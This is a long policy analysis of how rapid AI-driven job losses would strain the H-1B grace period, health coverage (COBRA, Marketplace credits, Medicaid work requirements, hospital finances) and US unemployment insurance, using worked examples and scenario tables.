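H-1B workers who lose their jobs can use the grace period to find new ones only if other employers are hiring. About two-thirds of the H-1B petitions that USCIS approves each year are for computer-related jobs, so a fall in demand for programmers would affect most holders at the same time. An American programmer could take work as an estate agent or a bus driver, but an H-1B worker generally has to find a job that requires a specialised degree, at a firm willing to pay the legal and filing costs.

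The largest H-1B sponsors include the outsourcing companies Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and HCL Tech and the consultancies Deloitte, PwC and Ernst & Young, according to Reuters. These firms sell the kind of office and software work that AI does increasingly well. If their clients buy less of it, the firms that would normally hire laid-off H-1B workers will be laying off their own. They may also be wary of the publicity from hiring H-1B workers during layoffs. In September 2026 President Trump ordered closer scrutiny of employers accused of laying off Americans while using the programme, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

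In December 2007, as the recession began, the median unemployed American had been looking for work for a little over eight weeks, almost exactly the length of the 60-day grace period. By mid-2010 the median was about 25 weeks. Those figures cover all unemployed people, and computer workers usually find jobs faster, but the comparison suggests that the grace period, already tight in a good year, would be too short for most people when hiring stops.

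### How many laid-off workers found new sponsors

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many laid-off visa holders find a new job within the 60-day deadline. The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted about 165,000 technology layoffs worldwide in 2022 and 264,000 in 2023, but it did not record visa status. In late 2022, the jobs site ZipRecruiter surveyed people who had recently started new jobs after losing technology jobs. Nearly four in ten had found one within a month, and 79 percent within three months, so the share who did so within 60 days falls between those figures. The survey left out everyone who was still looking and did not separate visa holders from other workers, so it probably makes the search look easier than it was.

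The most direct figure comes from DHS, as reported by Boundless. In an average year between fiscal 2021 and 2025, new employers filed petitions for 3,795 workers within 60 days of the old employer withdrawing its own. About 99 percent of these workers were on H-1B visas. The period includes the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, but a five-year average doesn't show what happened in the worst year, and the data end in September 2025.

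The average of 3,795 is hard to interpret because DHS does not report how many workers lost their jobs. American employers lay off or discharge about 1 percent of their workers each month, or nearly 13 percent a year. If H-1B workers lost their jobs at only a quarter of that rate, roughly 23,000 of the 730,000 holders FWD.us estimates would lose their jobs each year, and 3,795 would be about one in six of them.

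Fewer than five out of six may have had to leave. Some former employers withdraw their petitions late or not at all, so the count can miss workers who transferred in the meantime. Other laid-off workers switch to a spouse's visa or go back to university. Some of the workers DHS counted had resigned rather than been laid off. The true success rate could be well above one in six. The government could calculate it by matching its own records of withdrawals, new petitions and departures.

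If H-1B workers lost jobs at the national rate, about 1,500 a year would lose them in the slow case, well within the number of transfers that already happen. In the recession-speed case, about 22,000 a year would lose their jobs. In the fast case, 73,000 would lose their jobs in one year, putting another 55,000 spouses and children at risk, and a smooth outcome would require about 19 times as many timely transfers as DHS counted. If computer jobs disappeared at three times the average rate, about 168,000 H-1B workers would lose their jobs in the fast case.

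### The $100,000 payment

Missing the deadline could also make a worker much more expensive to hire. In September 2025 Trump issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with certain new H-1B petitions. The payment applied to workers who would get their visas through consulates abroad, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), so a normal transfer inside the country was exempt. But under USCIS guidance from October 2025, a petition for someone who had already fallen out of status could require the payment, so a company that filed on day 61 instead of day 60 might have owed it.

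Employers do not have to make the payment for now. A federal court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but a judge in Massachusetts struck it down on June 8, 2026. On July 24 an appeals court refused to revive it while the government appeals, according to CUPA-HR (2026), an association of university personnel staff. Trump extended the order in September, to run until September 21, 2027, and a second judge blocked it later that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026). Because the rulings conflict, the question could still reach the Supreme Court.

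DHS has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 on petitions that count toward the annual cap. Most laid-off H-1B workers have already been counted against the cap, so a transfer to a new employer would normally not incur that fee either.

### A working system and a bad result

An engineer who left in January would have lost status because the visa system worked as designed. USCIS itself could still run into trouble, because it pays for nearly all its work out of application fees. Immigration law lets DHS charge enough to recover "the full costs of providing" these services, and Shen (2026) cites this limit in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* to oppose the proposed charges for graduates. Fee income falls when people stop applying. In the summer of 2020, USCIS planned to furlough about 13,000 employees, roughly two-thirds of its staff, before it found enough savings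 to cancel the plan. Mass layoffs among H-1B workers would be a smaller shock, since their petitions are a small share of the millions of forms the agency handles. A backlog is more likely than a funding shortfall, because thousands of people would rush to apply for visitor status in the same few weeks.

### Whether the limit should be longer

DHS argues against any grace period on the grounds that Congress created the H-1B to fill particular jobs. It says the 60-day period "disconnects the alien's lawful status from the very basis of eligibility", as quoted in IANS's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026). Before 2017, a worker was generally out of status the day after the job ended. DHS also expects some employers to fill the vacant jobs with Americans, and it wants to spare officers the work of deciding who qualifies for the grace period, which they may have had to consider in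 more than 1.9 million filings since fiscal 2018.

Shen replies that DHS never calculated how many of those filings needed more than an initial review, or how much time the change would save. The statute that DHS now cites against the grace period also gave it the authority to create one. *Ending H-1B Grace Period Fails Cost-Benefit Test* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, objects on economic grounds. A short limit can also hurt American workers. Someone who risks deportation by leaving a job is less able to refuse low pay, which makes it easier for the employer to hold down everyone's wages.

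The argument about competition for jobs gets stronger when jobs are scarce, since each laid-off engineer who stays is another applicant for the few openings. But H-1B workers hold so few of the country's jobs that sending them home sooner would do little for most other laid-off workers, although it could help programmers in Seattle or San Jose.

In 2023 a presidential advisory commission recommended extending the grace period to 180 days, but DHS did not adopt the change. It would have helped many of the people laid off that year, when other firms were still hiring. It would help much less if AI displaced workers quickly, because workers can't find a new sponsor when the whole industry has stopped hiring. Families would still get time to sell a house and let the children finish the school year. Extending or abolishing the grace period is likely to be slow. The 2016 rule took about twelve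 and a half months from proposal to taking effect, by Manifest Law's count, even though few people opposed it. The proposal to abolish the 60 days had drawn 31,383 public comments by November 10, according to IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026).

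## Health insurance through an employer

Workers can lose their health coverage on the day they lose their jobs, whereas an H-1B worker can keep legal status for up to 60 days after a layoff. Federal law offers several replacements for that coverage, with different prices, deadlines and income tests. Two of them, the Marketplace and Medicaid, are becoming harder to get at a time when rapid displacement would send more people to them.

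A hypothetical payroll manager is 50, single, and earns $96,000 a year in a state that has expanded Medicaid. The employer ends the job on Friday, September 18, 2026, when the manager has earned about $69,000 in wages for the year. The company plan covers the manager until September 30.

### Paying for the old plan

If the manager had a working spouse, the easiest replacement would be the spouse's employer plan, which has to accept a family member who applies within 30 days of losing coverage. A single person usually looks first at COBRA, named after the Consolidated Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1985, which applies to employers with at least 20 workers. The plan may charge a former employee up to 102 percent of the full premium, which covers the worker's and employer's old shares plus 2 percent for administration.

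KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) puts the average annual premium at $9,804 for one person and $28,303 for a family.

| Coverage | Average monthly cost to an employee | Monthly cost under COBRA, at 102 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $139 | $833 |
| Family | $623 | $2,406 |

At 2025 prices, a family's monthly payment would have risen from $571 to $2,294 for the same insurance, because the employer would have stopped paying most of the bill.

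The manager has at least until November 29 to choose COBRA and 45 days after that choice to make the first payment. Coverage then reaches back to October 1. A healthy person can therefore wait and sign up only after an accident or a diagnosis, as long as the deadline hasn't passed and they can pay for every month since the old coverage ended.

Few unemployed people use COBRA. *The Impact of Job Displacement on Health Insurance Status* (Nishiyama, 2026) cites an estimate that about 130,000 of the 11.5 million unemployed adults under 65 had COBRA coverage in 2017, or roughly 1 percent. The Labor Department's 2024 count of everyone on COBRA was much higher, at 4.2 million, partly because people who quit, retire early or divorce can also use it.

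Congress has twice subsidized COBRA premiums during a downturn. In February 2009, fourteen months after the Great Recession began, it agreed to pay 65 percent of the premium for people laid off since September 2008. The subsidy lasted nine months at first and later fifteen, and people who had already turned COBRA down got a second chance to join. Hewitt Associates, a benefits consultancy, found that enrolment among eligible workers at large companies doubled from 19 to 38 percent, so most still did not sign up. With the same subsidy at 2026 prices, a family would pay $842 a month, more than it paid for coverage through the job. In 2021 Congress paid the whole premium for six months.

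An earlier programme, the Health Coverage Tax Credit, is closer to what displaced office workers might need. From 2002 it paid 65 percent of the health insurance premiums of certain workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and later it paid a larger share. Few eligible people claimed it, and Congress let it expire at the end of 2021.

### The Marketplace and the year's income

Losing job coverage opens a 60-day window to buy a Marketplace plan at any time of year. Insurers there cannot refuse someone because of a past illness. A federal tax credit pays part of the premium for people whose income qualifies:

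**monthly credit = price of the benchmark plan − (required share of income × yearly income ÷ 12)**

The benchmark is the second-cheapest silver (middle-tier) plan. The share of income a buyer must pay toward it rises with income, up to 9.96 percent in 2026. Suppose the benchmark costs a 50-year-old $900 a month. With an income of $62,000, the buyer pays $515 and the credit covers the other $385. The credit ends above four times the poverty line, which is $62,600 for a single person buying 2026 coverage. At $62,700 the buyer pays the full $900, so earning $700 more raises the buyer's premiums by about $4,600 a year.

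That income limit returned in January 2026. Congress had suspended it from 2021 to 2025 and capped everyone's share at 8.5 percent of income. According to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026), keeping the same plan would have cost enrollees 114 percent more on average once the enhanced credits expired. Many moved to cheaper plans, so their payments rose by 58 percent and their deductibles, which are what patients pay for care before insurance begins to pay, rose by 37 percent. Enrolment fell 13 percent, from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026. The Trump administration attributes the drop to its campaign against fraudulent enrolment. Whatever the mix of causes, many enrollees left when they faced a smaller price rise than laid-off workers face under COBRA, even though most enrollees still had incomes.

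The income test covers the whole calendar year. The payroll manager's $69,000 in wages already exceeds the $62,600 limit, so there is no credit for October, November or December, even though the salary has stopped. Severance pay and unemployment benefits also count as income. Someone earning $96,000 a year passes the limit in the last week of August and, if laid off after that, gets no credit until January.

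An earlier layoff can cause the opposite problem, a credit that has to be repaid. If the job had ended in February, the manager would have earned $16,000 and could have claimed a credit from March. But if a new job at the old salary began on July 1, the year's wages would reach $64,000, and the manager would have to repay the entire credit at tax time. A careful person might refuse the credit because a new job could mean repaying it.

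The calculation of credits starts again in January, based on estimated 2027 income. KFF estimates that marketplace premiums will rise by an average of 13 percent that year, and the government is tightening its checks on applicants, according to Hussein (2026), in *What to know about the Affordable Care Act's open enrollment period*. Under new limits that also take effect, most immigrants without green cards, including H-1B workers, lose access to the credits, so a laid-off engineer whose visa is about to lapse will have to pay full price.

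### Medicaid and the 80-hour rule

Medicaid generally looks at current monthly income, so high earnings in the spring generally don't disqualify someone who has no income in the autumn. In the 40 states that have expanded it, and in Washington, DC, it covers adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty line, which was $21,597 for one person in 2025, or about $1,800 a month. An unemployment benefit of more than about $415 a week puts a single person over the limit, so the payroll manager may not qualify until the benefits run out in late March 2027. In the ten other states, a childless adult with no income usually gets neither Medicaid nor a Marketplace credit, because eligibility for the credits starts at the poverty line.

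Suppose the manager bought no insurance because they expected to find a job soon, which Nishiyama suggests is one reason for low enrolment. By April 2027 the right to choose COBRA has long expired, and Medicaid is the only free coverage left.

From January 2027, the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 will require most adults in Medicaid's expansion group to show 80 hours a month (about 18 a week) of work, community service or similar activity. KFF's *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions* (2025) describes the main steps. When someone applies, the state must check at least the month before and may check up to three months. It must check again at least every six months. If it cannot confirm the hours or an exemption, the person has 30 days to supply proof before losing coverage or being refused. Parents of children aged 13 and under, pregnant women and people the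 law calls "medically frail" are exempt.

KFF gives the example of a man who is out of work in April and May, works 80 hours in June and applies in July. A state that looks back one month would accept him, but a state that looks back three months would refuse him, even though he is working again.

The payroll manager, out of work since September, would fail either test. The state might not refuse the application in April, though, because in November 2026 the administration gave states the option of not enforcing the rule until June 30, 2027, according to *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026). After that, states will have to refuse people in the manager's position unless an exception applies. Anyone refused for missing the work test also loses the right to Marketplace credits, so the manager, with no income, would have to pay full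 price for any coverage.

The new work requirement makes Medicaid job-linked for the adults it covers. A shop assistant on Medicaid who lost a job in 2025 kept the coverage, but from 2027 the same layoff could end it at the next six-monthly eligibility check. Before Congress passed the law, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a similar version of the requirement would apply to 18.5 million people a year and leave 4.8 million more uninsured in 2034. That estimate did not assume any wave of AI displacement.

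### The exception for high unemployment

States may exempt people who live in counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent or 1.5 times the national rate, whichever is lower.

| National unemployment | Threshold for a county | Does a county at 7 percent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 6 percent | Yes |
| 5 percent | 7.5 percent | No |
| 7 percent | 8 percent | No |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | No |

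A county with 7 percent unemployment therefore qualifies when national unemployment is low, but loses the exception if unemployment elsewhere rises to the same level. The exception works well for a town whose factory has closed but badly for layoffs spread evenly across the country, the pattern that Manning and Aguirre's figures on vulnerable office workers suggest. If AI raised unemployment to 7 percent in every county at once, no county would qualify. On early 2026 figures, 133 counties qualified in states that had adopted the exception or might adopt it.

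Those 133 counties contain about 1.4 million people, 7.5 percent of the expansion group, according to KFF's *A Look at the High Unemployment Hardship Exception to Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Nine in ten of those people live in California, New York, Michigan, New Jersey and Oregon. Indiana, Iowa, Missouri and Oklahoma told KFF they do not plan to use the exception, and twelve other states had not decided.

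In the recession-speed and fast cases, unemployment of 10 to 13 percent would eventually push most counties past 8 percent, though possibly after a delay. KFF used twelve-month averages, as the food stamp programme does for a similar exemption. If unemployment rose steadily from 4 to 13 percent in a year, the monthly rate would pass 8 percent in the sixth month, but the twelve-month average would not pass it until the eleventh. By then most layoffs would have happened, and many of the people affected would already have applied and been refused.

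States could also fail to administer the work test properly. Checking 18.5 million people twice a year would require about 37 million checks, before any surge in applications. When Arkansas tried a similar rule, 18,000 people lost coverage, and researchers found that many had not known about the requirement or could not manage the paperwork. In mid-November 2026, states were still having trouble preparing, according to News From The States' *States struggle to impose new Medicaid work rules, even with 6-month reprieve* (2026). The law gives the federal health secretary one quick remedy, which is to exempt a state until the end of 2028 if it is making a "good faith" effort to comply.

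### How many laid-off workers lost coverage

The best evidence on whether these replacements work comes from before the work rule. *Job Loss and Health Insurance Coverage* (Schaller and Zerpa, 2026) used surveys that follow the same people over time to compare the coverage of workers who lost jobs involuntarily with that of similar workers, before and after the loss. Before 2014, when the main parts of the Affordable Care Act took effect, losing a job reduced the share of people with any health insurance by about 16 percentage points, and the effect lasted more than a year. Afterwards, the drop was about 10 points and people regained coverage faster, with middle-income workers gaining the most.

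Nishiyama's study used monthly survey data on 486 people who lost jobs between 2014 and 2016, and compared those displaced earlier with those displaced later. The share covered through their own employer fell by 18 percentage points within a month and was still 17 points lower after a year. Medicaid enrolment had risen by 12.5 points after a year in states that had expanded the program, which made up part of the gap, but it did not rise in other states. Purchases of individual insurance, including Marketplace plans, hardly changed at any income level.

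Workers whose household income had been at least four times the poverty line fared worse in one respect. Their loss of employer coverage grew from 18 percentage points after one month to 24 after a year, and Medicaid did not help them. These estimates are based on only a few hundred people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the finding matters because managers and professionals hold many of the jobs exposed to AI.

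According to the health news organisation Tradeoffs, an earlier study by Sumit Agarwal and Benjamin Sommers found that job loss raised the uninsured rate by about 5 percent in 2011–2013 and not at all in 2014–2016. They credited Medicaid and the Marketplace. Schaller and Zerpa, however, still find a 10-point loss after 2014, so it seems unwise to assume that these replacements ever covered everyone.

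Schaller and Zerpa attribute the 6-point improvement to more people already having public coverage when they lost their jobs and fewer losing coverage afterwards. The return of the Marketplace income limit does little to undermine either change, because the same limit applied from 2014 to 2020. The Medicaid work rule threatens both. If it had kept out half of the displaced workers who joined Medicaid in Nishiyama's expansion states, about 6 in every 100 displaced workers there would have gone without that coverage, a loss as large as the entire improvement. The exemptions for parents and people in poor health would protect some of them. Childless adults in their forties and fifties, like the payroll manager, would lose the most.

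Losing insurance also affects how much medical care people use. Schaller and Stevens, in *Short-run Effects of Job Loss on Health Conditions*, found that workers who had been insured mainly through the job they lost visited doctors less often and used fewer prescription drugs. They found little evidence that displaced workers as a whole used less care.

### Why the plans themselves would survive

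Rapid layoffs would endanger employers' health plans much less than the workers who lose their coverage. According to KFF's survey, 71 percent of covered workers are in self-funded plans, in which the employer pays medical bills from its own money instead of buying insurance. At firms with 200 or more workers, the share is 85 percent. Such a plan has no separate fund that must last for years, and its costs fall when members leave.

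COBRA can somewhat raise a plan's cost per remaining worker after a layoff, because the people most willing to pay for it tend to be those who expect large medical bills. Suppose a company covers 1,000 workers at an average cost of $20,000 a year and lays off 300. Sixty of them choose COBRA, and their care costs $30,000 each. They pay 102 percent of the average, or $20,400, which leaves the plan $576,000 short. That is about $820 for each of the 700 remaining workers, or 4 percent of the cost of covering them, a noticeable increase that the plan would survive.

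A plan can still end when its employer fails, and COBRA rights generally end with it. When Bethlehem Steel collapsed in the early 2000s, about 95,000 retirees and dependants lost their health benefits. AI displacement could cause fewer such losses, because a company that replaces half of its accounts department with software and remains profitable has no reason to close its health plan.

Coverage at small firms is more fragile. EBRI found that the long decline in the share of employers offering coverage was concentrated among them. *Fewer Small US Employers Offering Health Insurance*, an article from the New Jersey business association NJBIA, reports a warning from Paul Fronstin, who directs EBRI's health research, that premiums rising faster than wages "could accelerate the erosion" among firms with fewer than 100 workers. Many small employers have moved to "level-funded" plans, which combine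 a little self-funding with insurance against large claims. These plans cover 38 percent of insured workers at firms with 10 to 199 staff. Unlike ordinary small-firm insurance, they can charge more if the staff are in poor health, so one seriously ill employee could make the plan unaffordable for a firm in a year when it is also losing customers.

AI could also leave some firms too small to be legally required to offer insurance. The Affordable Care Act requires employers with 50 or more full-time or equivalent workers to offer affordable coverage or pay a penalty. If AI allowed a company of 60 people to run with 40, the requirement would lapse after its headcount for the year fell below 50. The remaining 40 workers could then lose their coverage as well.

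EBRI describes employer coverage as resilient, and its record supports that. Since 1996, between 75 and 81 percent of private-sector workers have been eligible for coverage, through three recessions and the passage of the Affordable Care Act. Nearly all firms with 200 or more workers still offer it. But this record describes what employers do for the people they employ. KFF's figures show why that is only part of the question:

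**share of workers covered by their employer = share at firms that offer coverage × share of those who are eligible × share of those who sign up**

In 2026 that share is 0.92 × 0.80 × 0.74, or a little over half, in line with the 55 percent that KFF reports. Multiplying it by the number of jobs gives the number of insured workers. The evidence of resilience concerns the share, but displacement would reduce the number of jobs. Even if every remaining employer kept its plan unchanged, losing 16 million jobs would take millions of people off employer plans.

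The share could fall too, although more slowly. Employers first offered health insurance widely when workers were scarce, and they would need it less for recruiting if unemployment reached 10 percent. They have begun to pass on costs even without such high unemployment. In 2026, 44 percent of large employers that offer coverage raised the amount workers pay towards it, and the average worker's payment for family coverage rose by 9 percent, according to *Job-Based Health Plan Costs Rise, With Little Relief in Sight* (Appleby 2026). The tax break for insurance still gives employers a reason to keep it. Large employers kept their plans throughout the Great Recession, so they seem more likely to cut what the plans pay for than to drop them altogether.

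### Coverage lost at each speed

The rough estimates below use the earlier figures that 46 percent of private-sector workers are in their own employer's plan and that each policy covers about 1.9 people. *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports 70.4 million covered workers, which is 44 percent of all payroll jobs and close to the 46 percent figure. The low end of each range assumes that layoffs are spread evenly across the private sector. The high end assumes that they fall on managers, professionals and office staff, of whom an average of 59 percent are in their own employer's plan.

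| Case | Workers leaving their employer's plan | People at risk, including families | Displaced workers left uninsured, at past rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 3 million jobs over ten years | 1.4–1.8 million | 2.6–3.4 million | 0.3–0.5 million |
| Recession-speed: 10 million over two years | 4.6–5.9 million | 8.7–11.3 million | 1.0–1.6 million |
| Fast: 16 million within a year | 7.4–9.5 million | 14–18 million | 1.6–2.6 million |

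The last column applies Schaller and Zerpa's coverage losses of 10 and 16 percentage points to the number of jobs lost. These estimates are probably too low because they leave out spouses and children, and because the workers Schaller and Zerpa studied lost their jobs in years when other employers were hiring. In the fast case, many more people would still be looking for a job with insurance a year later.

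The method does reasonably well on the Great Recession. For the 8.7 million jobs lost, it predicts that about 7.6 million people would leave employer coverage. Census Bureau figures show that employer coverage fell from about 177 million people in 2007 to about 170 million in 2009. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because small firms were already dropping their plans.

In the slow case, few people would lose coverage through a layoff, since employers could shrink mostly by not replacing people who leave. Young people who never get a job with insurance would be affected first. The Affordable Care Act lets them stay on a parent's plan until they turn 26, so the hiring slump that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among 22- to 25-year-olds may barely show in the coverage figures yet. Someone who left university in 2024 at 22 and still lacks a job with insurance will reach the age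 limit in 2028.

The recession-speed case could be the most difficult for Medicaid. For more than a year, national unemployment would be high enough to raise the county unemployment threshold for the exception to 8 percent, but too low for most counties to reach it. States would be refusing unemployed applicants as more people lost their jobs. In the fast case, coverage would fall before any agency could respond, but most counties would qualify for the exception by the end of the first year in states that use it.

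### Hospitals and the private patients who pay more

Hospitals stand to lose money even if every displaced worker finds other coverage, because insurers pay very different prices for the same treatment. In 2022 employers and private insurers paid hospitals about two and a half times what Medicare would have paid, according to the research organisation RAND. Hospitals use these higher payments to make up for lower ones from public programmes.

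Suppose a hospital has 1,000 similar patients, 300 of them privately insured. Private insurers pay $25,000 for each, and Medicare and Medicaid pay $10,000 for each of the other 700, so the hospital receives $14.5 million. In the fast case, roughly one in ten people with employer coverage would lose it. If 15 of the hospital's private patients move to Medicaid and another 15 become uninsured and can pay only $2,000 each, the hospital receives $570,000 less, or about 4 percent, for treating the same number of people.

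A loss of that size would wipe out the surplus of many hospitals, which commonly keep only a few cents of each dollar they take in. Federal law requires their emergency departments to examine and stabilise anyone who arrives, insured or not. Some uninsured people would put off planned operations, which would lower hospitals' costs a little but also remove some of their most profitable work.

The Medicaid work rule makes this worse. In the example, the hospital receives $10,000 for a displaced worker on Medicaid and $2,000 for one without insurance. It would lose $450,000 if all 30 patients joined Medicaid and $690,000 if none did. States would pay part of the cost of covering the extra enrollees, which gives them a reason to be less generous during a downturn.

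Bills take weeks or months to settle, so a hospital's revenue would probably start to fall a few months after the layoffs began. Big-city hospitals with many patients in professional jobs would lose the most revenue, and they tend to have larger reserves. Small rural hospitals have fewer privately insured patients, but many already run at a loss, and losing a handful of patients from the county's main office employer could force one to close its maternity ward.

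## Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of laid-off workers' pay while they look for another job. It is the only one of the seven institutions designed for layoffs. Even so, claims overwhelmed most state offices in 2020, and many state funds ran out of money both then and after 2008. Payments continued each time because the federal government lent the states money to cover the shortfall.

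### Who pays

The United States has 53 unemployment insurance programmes, one for each state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Federal law sets the broad rules, and each state decides who qualifies, how much claimants receive and what employers pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

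Employers pay a federal tax and a state tax. The federal tax is 6.0 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, but employers in states that follow the federal rules get 5.4 points back, so they usually pay 0.6 percent, or $42 a worker. The federal tax covers administration, loans to states and half the cost of extended benefits. The state tax pays for ordinary benefits. States must tax at least the first $7,000 of pay, and some tax far more. Washington State, for example, taxes the first $78,200.

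An employer's state tax rate rises with the benefits its former workers collect, up to a maximum. This system, called experience rating, discourages layoffs and recovers some of their cost, but it recovers little from a firm that shrinks permanently. Suppose a company replaces half of its 1,000 office workers with software in a state that uses the federal minimums, taxing only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages at a top rate of 5.4 percent. If two-thirds of the 500 laid-off workers claim benefits for 26 weeks at the national average of $492 a week, they collect about $4.3 million. The company then pays at most $378 a year for each of its 500 remaining workers, or $189,000, and would need more than 22 years to cover those benefits. States with low taxes often pay smaller benefits, but other employers would still pay most of the cost.

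The tax increase also comes late. In Washington State, benefits paid between July 2021 and June 2025 determine the 2026 rates, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Forecast* (2026). The department expected to pay out $2.4 billion in 2026 and collect $1.8 billion, down from $2.1 billion in 2025. State law adds a surcharge when the fund holds less than seven months of benefits, so employers will probably pay more from 2027.

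### What a displaced office worker receives

Most states pay half of a claimant's previous weekly wage up to a cap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). The cap greatly affects well-paid workers. The payroll manager on $96,000 earned $1,846 a week, half of which is $923. In Massachusetts, where the cap was $1,051 in July 2025, the manager would get the full $923. Someone with the same salary in Mississippi, where the cap is $235, would get 13 percent of their old pay. Over 26 weeks, the benefits would total about $24,000 in Massachusetts and $6,100 in Mississippi.

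In the year to July 2026, the average unemployment benefit was $492.33 a week and people collected it for an average of 15.9 weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. About 36 percent used up all the benefits they were entitled to. Benefits in Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, published by Equitable Growth, a research organisation that favours a larger safety net.

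Office workers are more likely than others to get severance pay. Some states postpone or reduce unemployment benefits while it lasts, and others ignore it. A postponement may do no harm if the worker can still claim the full number of weeks later. Accepting a voluntary buyout is riskier, because a state may treat it as quitting and pay no benefits.

Long job searches are a bigger problem. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but eleven had shorter limits in spring 2025, according to *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). In Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina the limit was 12 weeks. The average unemployed person in 2024 had been out of work for 21.6 weeks, long enough to exhaust benefits in those three states. Displaced accountants competing for a shrinking number of accounting jobs would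 probably be out of work longer.

### Who collects and who doesn't

The share of unemployed people who receive benefits, called the recipiency rate, has been just under one-third in recent years, according to Cramer and Nunn. It may have fallen since. In February 2026, 1.85 million people were drawing state benefits and 7.57 million were unemployed, a ratio of about one in four, based on figures in *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights. The rate varies widely between states. In 2024 it was about 9 percent in Kentucky and nearly 59 percent in Minnesota, according to NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience* (2025).

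Much of the gap comes from eligibility rules, which exclude people who quit, have too little recent pay on record or have used up their weeks of benefits. Cramer and Nunn estimate that about 46 percent of unemployed people were eligible in 2024. That is probably somewhat high, because they could not tell from survey data whether people had earned enough to qualify. Long unemployment spells and shorter state limits on how long benefits last have each cut eligibility by two to three percentage points since 2000.

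The rules also exclude people whom AI could hurt early. About 16.5 million Americans were self-employed in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. A freelance translator whose clients switch to software usually can't claim benefits, because no employer paid unemployment tax on the work. Young people who miss out on first jobs in occupations exposed to AI also rarely appear in the claims figures.

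Many eligible people never apply. Among those who gave a reason other than eligibility, a quarter expected to be back at work soon, a fifth disliked the programme or felt they didn't need it, and 9 percent didn't know about it or couldn't finish the application. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University told Fortune that better-educated and higher-paid workers are much more likely to apply (Munis 2026, *AI layoffs are coming*), so displaced office workers might claim more often than average. The California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* project is studying this question but has not yet published results.

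Because few unemployed workers collect benefits, claims are a poor early warning of displacement. New claims fell to 181,000 in the last week of November 2026, the lowest since 1969 (ABC News, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026). The four-week average was 194,000, down from a recent peak of about 251,000 in June 2023 (Brown, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, 2026). Employers are in fact laying off few people. But in Florida, unemployment rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent during 2025 while the number of people collecting benefits fell by 13 percent. In Arkansas and Arizona, unemployment rose by at least half a percentage point while the number collecting fell by more than a fifth.

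### The breakdown of 2020

In March 2020, weekly unemployment claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million within a few weeks. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. Nearly every state's computer system crashed under the load in April, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore 2026), a brief for NELP. Claims staff worked extreme hours, often while learning to do the job from home. In mid-March, Congress had sent states $1 billion for extra administration, which Evermore considers too little and too late.

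States made 29.7 million first payments of unemployment benefits in fiscal year 2020, up from 5.1 million in fiscal 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*. Most of the 2020 payments came in the six months from April to September.

Congress then asked the same offices to run several new programmes. The three largest were these, with totals from the Congressional Research Service.

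| Emergency programme | What it paid | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation | An extra $600 a week until late July 2020, and $300 a week from late December 2020 to September 2021 | $443.6 billion |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Benefits for the self-employed, gig workers and others who normally can't claim | $131.8 billion |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | More weeks for people who had used up their benefits | $85.3 billion |

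Congress meant the extra $600 to bring the average claimant close to full pay. It chose a flat sum because many state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned.

When that supplement lapsed in July 2020, President Trump created a replacement from disaster-relief money. Fewer than half the states had set it up when the money ran out on September 5. Congress renewed the emergency programmes in late December, just before millions of people were due to lose all benefits, but payments still paused while states reprogrammed their systems. By then many states were also demanding repayment. The Labor Department had told them in the autumn that self-employed claimants needed a pandemic-related reason for every week they had claimed, but several states had asked for one only once. Anyone who missed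 the follow-up question officially owed the money back.

From May 2020, international crime rings filed large numbers of false claims, and some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Massachusetts wrongly drew about $2 billion of federal emergency money and agreed in January 2025 to repay it.

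The programmes nevertheless did most of what Congress intended. They paid $850 billion to 53 million people, by Evermore's count. The share of unemployed workers receiving benefits reached as much as 88 percent, although it was 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida, according to Equitable Growth. More than a fifth of Florida's claimants ran out of benefits during 2020, compared with 6 percent nationally.

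### Whether the offices would fail again

The fast case would be far less sudden than 2020. Losing 16 million jobs over a year would displace about 308,000 workers a week. If all of them applied, weekly claims would rise from about 194,000 to 500,000, or two and a half times the present level, whereas claims rose thirtyfold in 2020. A better comparison is early 2009, when weekly claims peaked at about 665,000 and state offices were slow and hard to reach but kept paying benefits.

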